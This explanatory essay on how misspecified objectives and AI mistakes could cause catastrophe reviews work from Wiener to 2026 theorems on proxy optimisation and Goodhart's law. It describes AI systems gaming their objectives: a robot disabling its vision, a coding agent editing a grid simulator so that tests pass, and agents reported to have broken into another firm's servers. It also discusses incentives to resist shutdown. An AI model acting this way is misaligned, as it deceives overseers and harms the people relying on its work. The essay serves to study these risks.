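# How accidents and incompletely specified objectives could cause catastrophe once AGI makes weighty decisions for society

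## What counts as an accident, and when a machine's decision carries weight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, so that a single system could plan a hospital's budget, diagnose its patients and repair its software. Researchers dispute whether any current system qualifies. Some who plan for AGI use a numerical threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety and security approach for a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

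If governments, firms and hospitals let AGI systems make important decisions, a fault in one system could hurt a great many people without anyone intending it. The system's goal might leave out something people care about, or the goal might be fine but the system wrong about the world. The amount of harm depends on what people and other machines do with the faulty decision, and on whether anyone can stop it in time.

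### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, had already raised this worry in December 1959, in a Chicago lecture on machines that learn. *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener rejected the assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. Learning programs for checkers were already a counterexample, because after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them.

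Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long it would take. A machine that works faster than its operators can finish a task long before they understand its method, and by then their criticism cannot change the outcome. A working off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

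Wiener's examples were everyday ones, except for nuclear war. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the nuclear example, a learning machine in charge of the button would have to train on war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but destroys the nation. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interrupt it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

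Both parts of that condition matter. The bottle factory's purpose is wrong from the first day, but the owner is ruined because he stops production six months too late. Wiener was arguing from fables and thought experiments, and apart from the checkers programs he reported no machine that had behaved this way.

### Where an accident starts

AI researchers now have more exact terms for what Wiener called "purpose". A *specification* is everything designers use to convey the behaviour they want: instructions, rewards, examples, rules and tests. In the bottle factory, the specification is one line, "make as many bottles as possible". A *proxy objective* is a measurable goal given to a system in place of what its designers care about. The factory's proxy for profit was the number of bottles. *Specification failure* is harm that occurs because the specification omits or misstates something important.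 One kind, *specification gaming* or reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper's commonly cited classification sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot for illustration.

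The designer may have written down the wrong objective. In that case the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster (a negative side effect), or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Side effects are a general risk because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. A tiny gain on the task can then justify a large disruption elsewhere, and no designer can list in advance everything the robot should leave undisturbed. Alternatively, the designer knows the right objective but cannot check the robot's behavior against it often. People can tell the robot whether a stray phone belongs to someone, but not every time it finds one. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. Their remaining two problems arise in learning, even when the objective is correct. A robot experimenting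 with mopping strategies may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or it may carry habits learned in an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ from those of training).

Part of their purpose was to shift discussion of accidents from superintelligence to faults that researchers could study immediately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real deployments and focused on what the technical categories leave out.

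Failures can also arise in execution, which Amodei and colleagues mention only in passing, as implementation errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives execution equal standing with specification and learning, and traces a failure to any of the three or to some interaction among them. To illustrate the difference, suppose a regional health authority lets an AI system decide which patient gets which hospital bed.

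The authority asks the system to shorten the average wait for a bed. The system starts discharging frail patients a day early, because its objective doesn't include what happens to them at home. It also records trolleys in corridors as beds. Better training would not help, because the fault is in the objective and a more capable system would only find more shortcuts like these.

Now suppose the authority writes a better objective, to minimize deaths and lasting injuries in the region, and the system does well on it for three ordinary winters. Then a new infection arrives whose victims look stable on admission and collapse two days later. A fault in what the system learned from past records leads it to send them to general wards and hold the intensive-care beds for the kind of patient it expects. Senior doctors review only a small sample of its allocations, and for some time the sample looks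 normal.

A failure of execution can happen even when the system has the right objective and judges every patient correctly. For example, a ward's message that a bed is occupied might arrive late, so two ambulances drive to the same bed.

The second and third versions are *mistakes*: harmful decisions by a system whose objective is sound, caused by false beliefs, poor generalisation or unreliable execution. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. An *accident* is harm that neither developers nor users intended, whether from a specification failure or a mistake, so all three versions of the hospital case would qualify. Specification failures and mistakes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A bad objective or a bad prediction may lead a system to send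 a patient home too early, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically blaming the objective, since a trained system does not necessarily maximise the criterion it was trained on.

### Accidents, misuse and adversaries

Intent separates accidents from misuse and misalignment. In *misuse*, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure, or an administrator orders the bed system to favour patients who have bribed him. In *misalignment*, the system itself deliberately works against people. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it "knows" are false but that survive human checking.

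The boundary between accidents and misalignment is not sharp. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include biases a model absorbed in training, so they would probably count as misalignment some of what Amodei and colleagues would call accidents, such as the trolleys recorded as beds. An incomplete objective can also lead a system towards opposing people, even if it doesn't hate them. If the system scores better by continuing to run than by accepting a shutdown, its objective favours resisting the shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki make this argument but caution that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed.

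The remedies can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but they also argue that many current techniques for making systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Making a hospital system follow instructions faithfully makes it safer when the health authority controls it, but also lets a corrupt administrator do more harm with it.

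In engineering, an accident can be someone's fault, although the word can also suggest that nobody was to blame. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who describes an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". They prefer to reserve "accidental" for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and call the foreseeable ones negligent. The wider sense is more useful for discussing catastrophe, because harm caused by carelessness is still unintended.

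One of their negligent cases is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. By their account, the software dismissed her as a false alarm, after too many reactions to real false alarms had made the ride jerky. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, say instead that the car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. On this account, they did so because an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. In both accounts, people had traded caution for smoothness. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that sorting risks into accident and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm and away from the incentives that led up to it. They call those incentives *structural* causes, which can produce accidents without being accidents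 themselves.

Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering works well when no adversary is looking for gaps, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they note this is partly because "severe" is a very high bar. Their argument is strong for systems that people introduce in stages and test as they go. But one of their four remedies is to avoid deploying AI where the stakes are extreme, and a society that let AGI make its weightiest decisions would have given up that remedy.

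### The weight of a decision

The *weight of a decision* is how much changes if the decision is wrong, given who acts on it and whether anyone can stop it. A wrong bed allocation carries little weight when a ward nurse treats it as a suggestion, but a lot when it redirects every ambulance in the region at once.

A decision can carry great weight without being difficult or requiring intelligence. Amodei and colleagues give an example in their discussion of *empowerment*, a mathematical measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. If a system can only choose whether to press a button that cuts electricity to a million houses, this measure gives it a single bit of influence, because the choice is simple, even though the consequences are enormous.

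They also suggested that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, have relatively limited potential for harm, whereas systems that directly control something like an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. This holds only if someone actually judges the recommendations. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and that a text-only system can have large effects through the people who act on its output. For example, a nurse who accepts every suggestion because the ward is full provides very little check on the system.

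An AI system's decisions carry even more weight when it takes over part of a *collective decision system*, such as a market, legislature, agency or court, through which many people settle matters together. Institutions may hand over decisions for good reasons, because the AI seems quicker or more reliable, and still end up less able to challenge it.

### From an error to a catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a whole society or larger that is very hard or impossible to reverse. A week of misallocated beds in one region falls short of that, however many people die; a lasting breakdown of a country's food supply would not. Getting from the one kind of event to the other takes several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki arrange them in a chain that reduces to four links:

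1. An initial error has real effects.
2. The effects spread.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. The society loses the means to recover.

Two properties make the second link more likely. *Correlated failure* means many decisions go wrong at once for the same reason, as would happen if every hospital in a country ran the same bed system when the new infection arrived. *Tight coupling* means parts of a system are linked so directly that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in, as when a failed power line takes down the telephones that repair crews need. The third link repeats Wiener's point on a larger scale. People must notice the problem, have time to act and have a workable response. Switching off the original system may achieve little once other people and machines have acted on its output.

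Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in the chain needs its own evidence. Research on faulty objectives shows that particular failures happen, but it does not estimate the probability of extinction. Models of interdependent networks show that breakdowns can cascade from one network to another, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity could never rebuild. One link also doesn't automatically lead to the next. Redundant equipment, independent suppliers or an alert operator can break the chain at any point, and some routes skip a link. Their study is conceptual and offers no new measurements or estimates of how likely any of this is.

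The end of the chain needs the same care, because "catastrophe" covers outcomes with very different futures. A society may suffer enormous losses and still keep enough people, knowledge and organisation to rebuild, even if rebuilding takes generations. Sienicki and Sienicki set three extreme endpoints apart from this:

- *Extinction*: no living human remains.
- *Irreversible collapse*: people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
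- *Permanent disempowerment*: people may be numerous and even prosperous, but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with every realistic way of regaining it.

The size of a disaster does not show that it would cause extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. People live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who claims that humanity would go extinct has to explain what would kill the survivors of a global breakdown. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise, and a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that. Disempowerment may happen without a disaster, through a long run of delegated decisions after which nobody can take the authority back.

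A short formula keeps these claims apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI, E the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, and Q the probability of avoiding all three given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers endpoints that come with a catastrophe, and the second covers those that come without one, such as gradual disempowerment. To use made-up numbers, if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 and the chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards were 9 in 10, the first term would be 1 in 1,000. The identity only divides the total risk into parts, and looking at Q alone can mislead. A safeguard that prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes lowers Q even while the total risk falls, because the catastrophes that remain are the worse ones.

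## What strong optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Wiener's factory owner would have kept his business if he had asked for bottles that somebody would buy, but he would still have left out the safety of his workers, the river behind the factory and many other things he took for granted. People who write objectives always leave gaps like these. A strong system might find gaps that a weak one may never find, because exploiting a gap is often the easiest way to do better on the objective.

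Two mathematical models show how strong optimisation can make a mostly sensible objective destructive. In the first, from 2021, a system depletes whatever its objective omits to get more of what the objective includes. The second, from 2026, estimates how much information designers would have to give a very capable system before it could safely pursue a fixed goal. Both papers contain proofs, so the dispute is over whether their assumptions fit a real AI system.

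### Contracts and rewards

Lawyers and economists encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. An ideal contract with a builder would state the builder's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and in practice nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday, may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

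*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour, are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People who draft contracts don't foresee every event that might matter, such as a hurricane, and designers don't foresee every side effect. Both groups sometimes decide that covering a contingency isn't worth the effort. Contracts also leave out terms that no court could check, and reward functions leave out goals that nobody yet knows how to train a system on. Both groups may also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate, and developers may release a system with a rough reward that they plan to revise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable",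 and that designers should plan for them.

Missing information makes this harder. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a customer who orders groceries online and cannot watch the grocer choose them, so the grocer can get rid of food that is about to expire. The designer of an AI system may also not know, when she writes the objective, what options the system will discover.

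A hired worker copes with gaps in her instructions better than a robot. Suppose someone pays a woman for every box she carries across a room, and a vase of water appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the *implied terms* that courts and customs add to a written agreement. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes faces none of these consequences. Telling it that people dislike broken vases would not be enough, because its reward would be the same whether the vase broke or not.

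Improving the measurable part of an objective can make the result worse. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in 1991 that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test results, because the bonus draws effort away from goals that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers, and a strong reward for speed may make it less likely to do so.

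### Goodhart's law

The teachers' bonus is an example of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

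*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways that optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal it stands for, which Manheim and Garrabrant had described a year earlier: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly. Extremal Goodhart is more worrying for AI, because strong optimisation moves a system out of the range where the measure and the goal went together, and its behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

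*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the link between score and quality weakens during the training of large AI models. Early in training, high scores correspond to real quality. As optimisation continues, the model moves towards kinds of output that were rare in the scoring system's training data, and superficial signs of quality determine the scores of these outputs.

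Goodhart's law does not always hold, and sometimes it holds harmlessly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when it holds, writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. Suppose the health authority from the earlier example tests a million bed policies in a simulator and adopts the one with the highest score. M is the score, G is how good the policy really is, and ξ is the simulator's error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and the authority will probably adopt a good policy whose score is a little too high. But if the simulator is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the authority is likely to adopt a policy whose score is far too high.

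In the bell-curve case, the true goal can keep improving however hard the authority optimises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when G varies more than ξ and both are normally distributed, the average true value of the options that score above m is, for large m, about

[(Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov)] × m

where Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance between G and ξ. If the policies' real merit has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of merit. Among the very top scorers the correlation between score and merit still shrinks to zero, so the measure has ceased to be a good measure in Strathern's sense, but selecting on it still pays. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form. In the weak form the goal stops improving below its maximum, and in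 the strong form further optimisation drives it down.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can produce the strong form even when the measure correlates closely with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can be before selection may start to do harm. At a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, picking from anything narrower than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and picking safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their corresponding rule for bell-curve errors allows much stronger selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the measure stays informative until one picks roughly the best option in 50 billion.

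They also construct a case where optimising the measure leads to an infinitely bad outcome by the true goal, even though the measure's average error is zero. The case requires the largest errors to fall on the worst options. For the health authority, the simulator's largest errors would be about the most dangerous policies, perhaps because no hospital has ever tried them.

An ordinary test may not show what kind of errors a measure makes, because extreme errors are rare and a system that changes its surroundings can create new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a very simple recommender whose suggestions change what its user likes, and found strong Goodhart effects that a test on a fixed dataset would have missed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to the choice of a trained model, where the measure is the training objective and the options are all the models that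 training could produce.

### Running down what the objective omits

These statistical models treat the gap between measure and goal as random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a gap that arises because the objective includes only some of the things people value, all of which draw on the same limited resources.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world, s, consists of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility U rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, R(s) ≤ 0, prevents the world from having plenty of everything, because R also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. Designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.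 They assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their main results hold for any optimisation method.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the paper models as the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with varied content, a happy community and very little revenue, and then raises A and B equally while C and D fall equally.

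| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped. Revenue and engagement start out scarce, so giving up a little diversity and well-being increases them a lot, and true utility rises from 16 to 20. After that, each gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being given up for it, so true utility falls. The last step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy and lowers true utility by 1.86. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only A + B would see nothing unusual at the point where they should have stopped.

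Theorem 1 says where the process ends. Suppose the proxy is continuous and always rises with the attributes it names, and the robot's path settles at some final state s*. Then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

Every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached its final state.

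Ending at the floor may be harmless. In the recommender example the floor is zero, and a system that started at (1, 1, 1, 1) would raise true utility from 4 to 14.1 on its way there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. They call optimisation *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit is guaranteed to bring true utility down to u or lower. Theorem 2 says that the following two statements are equivalent:

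- For every u, the set {s : R(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

*Compact* means, roughly, that the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. If someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. By the theorem, if the set is compact, any omission can do arbitrarily great harm, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

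The loss of utility follows from compactness. Among the feasible states whose true utility is at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of these states is compact. Lowering an omitted attribute a little and spending the resources on a named one gives a state with an even higher proxy score, so its true utility must be below u. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its limit will eventually pass the highest score in that set, and after that it can only be in states with true utility below u.

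An example with two attributes shows how optimising only one of them can cause unlimited loss. Let true utility be a + b and let the constraint be exp(a) + exp(b) ≤ 2. The starting point (0, 0) already maximises true utility. A robot that maximises a alone can never raise it above ln 2, or about 0.69, and must keep lowering b to approach that limit. When a reaches 0.6, b is about −1.7. At 0.69 it is about −5.1, and at 0.693 about −8.1. If b has no lower bound, true utility falls without limit while a rises by less than 0.7.

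The damage here comes from leaving b out entirely. If the designers include b but give it only half the weight of a, the robot stops at a state just 0.12 worse than the best one. Even with one hundredth of the weight, the loss is limited to about 3.2. At least in this model, an objective that includes everything important with rough weights can therefore be much safer than one that specifies most of it precisely but omits the rest.

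The guaranteed loss also depends on each further unit of a requiring a larger cut in b. If the constraint were a + b ≤ 0, the robot would gain a full unit of a for each unit taken from b, however long it continued. A robot that wasted nothing would then keep true utility at zero forever, so a loss would no longer be guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to restore the guarantee. Many things people value probably have diminishing returns. For example, a second hospital in a small town does less good than the first.

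Real quantities usually have a minimum, so how bad things are at that minimum matters more than the possibility of unlimited loss. A video site with no diversity of content would be dull, whereas a country with no drinkable water would be uninhabitable. The harm also depends on which attributes the system can affect. A recommender cannot easily reduce the water supply to get more clicks, but an AGI that manages a country's industry might be able to sacrifice it for output.

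People raised similar worries informally before anyone had proved a theorem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with calling human value "fragile" in 2009. He meant that optimising the world for a slightly altered description of human values would produce a world that is worthless by the original values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which omitting one attribute has this effect, but they do not show that the real world meets them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that neither they nor several other researchers on Goodhart's law directly asked which models would be informative about human extinction.

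### How much a designer would have to say

Designers could respond by describing what they want in much more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that giving enough detail is impractical for a sufficiently capable system.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a whole history of what happens, and the *true reward* r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent doesn't know r* and instead gets a *proxy reward* r̂, which the designer might write in code or train on people's choices. The agent learns how the environment works, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, regardless of how the agent brought it about. A system trained to imitate people is instead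 scored directly on its actions.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two very ignorant ones. The first follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but doing little harm. They call the best average result of such a policy the *contemporary value*, V₀, and treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

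The other ignorant agent understands the world extremely well but pursues a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. It might try to make its camera images match some random pattern, and rearrange everything around it to do so. Marklund and colleagues call its best average result, over all such uninformed goals, the *primordial value*, V̄. They expect V̄ to be close to zero, far below V₀, with results varying little around it. Because of this gap between the two baselines, they think the danger comes from competence, since an agent with a bad goal needs skill to do much harm.

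The paper defines *catastrophe* as an average true reward below a safety threshold V†, which can be anywhere between a baseline q and V₀. Here q = V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results from optimising the best uninformed goal. This definition is much weaker than the everyday meaning of catastrophe. If the threshold is set at today's level, a system that makes the electricity supply slightly less reliable is catastrophic, even if engineers can fix the problem within a week. A proof of catastrophe in this sense therefore doesn't show that a society would suffer lasting harm.

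Marklund and colleagues have serious harm in mind. In their main example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its energy grid. If the agent did nothing, the grid would run as it does now, and if it wrote random code, the company would reject most of it. But if the agent is very capable, it could cause harm by pursuing a proxy reward that depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the limits. This might make the code fail its tests, so the agent also changes the simulator. The company sees passing tests and fewer outages, while the risk of an enormous blackout grows.

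The company could forbid both of these tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their Theorem 1 puts a number on this. Let I(r*; r̂) be the information that the proxy holds about the true reward, measured in bits. It is a lower limit on the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy. Let p be the highest *attainability* of any outcome, meaning the average chance that an agent which knows the environment could bring that outcome about if it tried. If the agent's average true reward is at least V†, and if certain assumptions hold, then

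I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x / y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x) / (1 − y))

The factor D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information. The factor 1/p grows as particular outcomes become harder to reach. If a designer describes one safe future and the agent turns out to be unable to produce it, she needs to describe another, and so on.

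A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how the two factors multiply. Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, and that outcomes fall into a million equally likely groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be when she writes the objective. The agent will go for whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half a million groups. By luck alone, it would do so in only about 10,000. Raising the chance of safety from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least

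0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

for each group, on average. A million groups therefore need about 2.33 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. If the attainability is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the total is 0.3 gigabytes.

Neither amount is prohibitive, since 0.3 gigabytes would fit on a cheap memory stick. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals because they assume that each outcome takes far more data to specify. In the grid example, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and software logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. If the contingency plan needs millions or billions of such outcomes, the designer would have to provide millions or billions of terabytes.

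This premise needs more support than Marklund and colleagues give it, because an outcome can take a lot of data to describe and still be easy to identify. By their own formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on what fraction of outcomes is safe. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits, even if describing it in full takes a terabyte. For identification to take a terabyte, the safe fraction would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. The fraction may be that small among all possible strings of data, because nearly all of them are gibberish, but a power grid would never produce most of those strings, and a designer doesn't need to rule out outcomes that can't happen. The relevant fraction is the share of safe outcomes among those an agent could realistically bring about, which Marklund and colleagues do not estimate.

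### Where the assumptions may fail

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the others. In reality, someone who likes a winter without blackouts would like it just as much if a single streetlight flickered in January. A proxy trained on a limited number of examples can learn patterns like this and apply them to outcomes that nobody has judged.

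Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and address it with Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells and assume that the agent generalises perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The winter with the flickering streetlight would be in the same cell as the winter without it. The bound keeps the same form, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell rather than of any single outcome. A cell is at least as easy to reach as any outcome in it, so less information is usually required.

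They argue that the factor may not fall by much. Suppose the environment has no randomness and similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. Then a cell is exactly as hard to reach as each of its members, and the factor stays in the millions or billions.

However, an agent may be able to reach a cell almost every time, even though it can rarely reach any particular member of it. A competent grid operator can nearly always get through the winter without a blackout, but nobody could make the winter match a given log line by line. If p for that cell is 0.9, the bound in the numerical example falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2.6 bits and is no longer useful.

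But a large cell can include outcomes that people value differently. "No blackouts this winter" includes a winter in which the agent loosened every safety limit and happened to avoid a blackout, which people would value less than a winter with a sound grid. Designers would have to divide the cell further, by the condition of the equipment, how honestly the tests were done and perhaps much else. The size of the bound depends heavily on how finely they would have to divide outcomes before everything in a cell was equally good, which is an open question. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

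The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. This may not hold, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where the two are related. People have built power grids, laws and hospitals to make good outcomes easier to reach, which would make the designer's task easier than the theorem implies. But wrecking something is often easier than keeping it running, which would make the task harder.

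Both papers' theorems of loss also assume that people set the objective once and never revise it. In practice, developers often revise objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can prevent the losses in their model. That remedy might fail for an AGI, which could, as Wiener worried, act too fast for people to intervene.

Judging only outcomes is also a real restriction. The utility could give its agent a rule such as "never edit the simulator", which applies however good the results look. Such a rule stops one kind of trick, but only if someone has thought of that trick. A broader rule, such as letting the agent do only what a human engineer would do, prevents more tricks but gives up much of the reason for using a superhuman system. Marklund and colleagues likewise point out that an outcome-based reward lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how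 to find one.

Finally, both theorems assume optimisation that is close to perfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot eventually pushes its proxy to the limit, and Marklund and colleagues' agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for its proxy. This assumption matters more in some cases than in others. In the recommender example, the system can get within about 1 per cent of the highest possible proxy score before true utility drops below its starting level. In the example with exponentials, the first step does harm. Nobody can say how much optimisation is safe without knowing more about the objective and the resources involved, although Marklund and colleagues prove that under mild conditions some limited amount can make even a crude proxy useful.

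Current AI systems do not match either model well. Developers often stop training early, or penalise a system for straying too far from an earlier version of itself, and then freeze it before people use it. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when it answers a question or edits a file. It might still behave as if it were pursuing some outcome that its training rewarded. Marklund and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish when a frozen system is safe.

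## How current AI systems exploit gaps in what they are told

About ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game learned to hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The game gave points for targets, and its designers had assumed that players would collect them on the way to the finish line. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the boat as an early example of the behaviour behind a much more serious event in July 2026, when the company's AI agents broke into another firm's servers.

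An *agent* today is usually a language model with tools. It can search through files, write programs and sometimes inspect the software that scores its work, whereas the boat could only steer. It therefore has many more ways to satisfy the literal wording of a task without doing what was intended, and researchers have begun to measure how often it uses them.

### How often systems game a task

In ordinary use, it can be hard to tell whether a shortcut was unwanted, so researchers build tasks with a known gap and count how often models exploit it.

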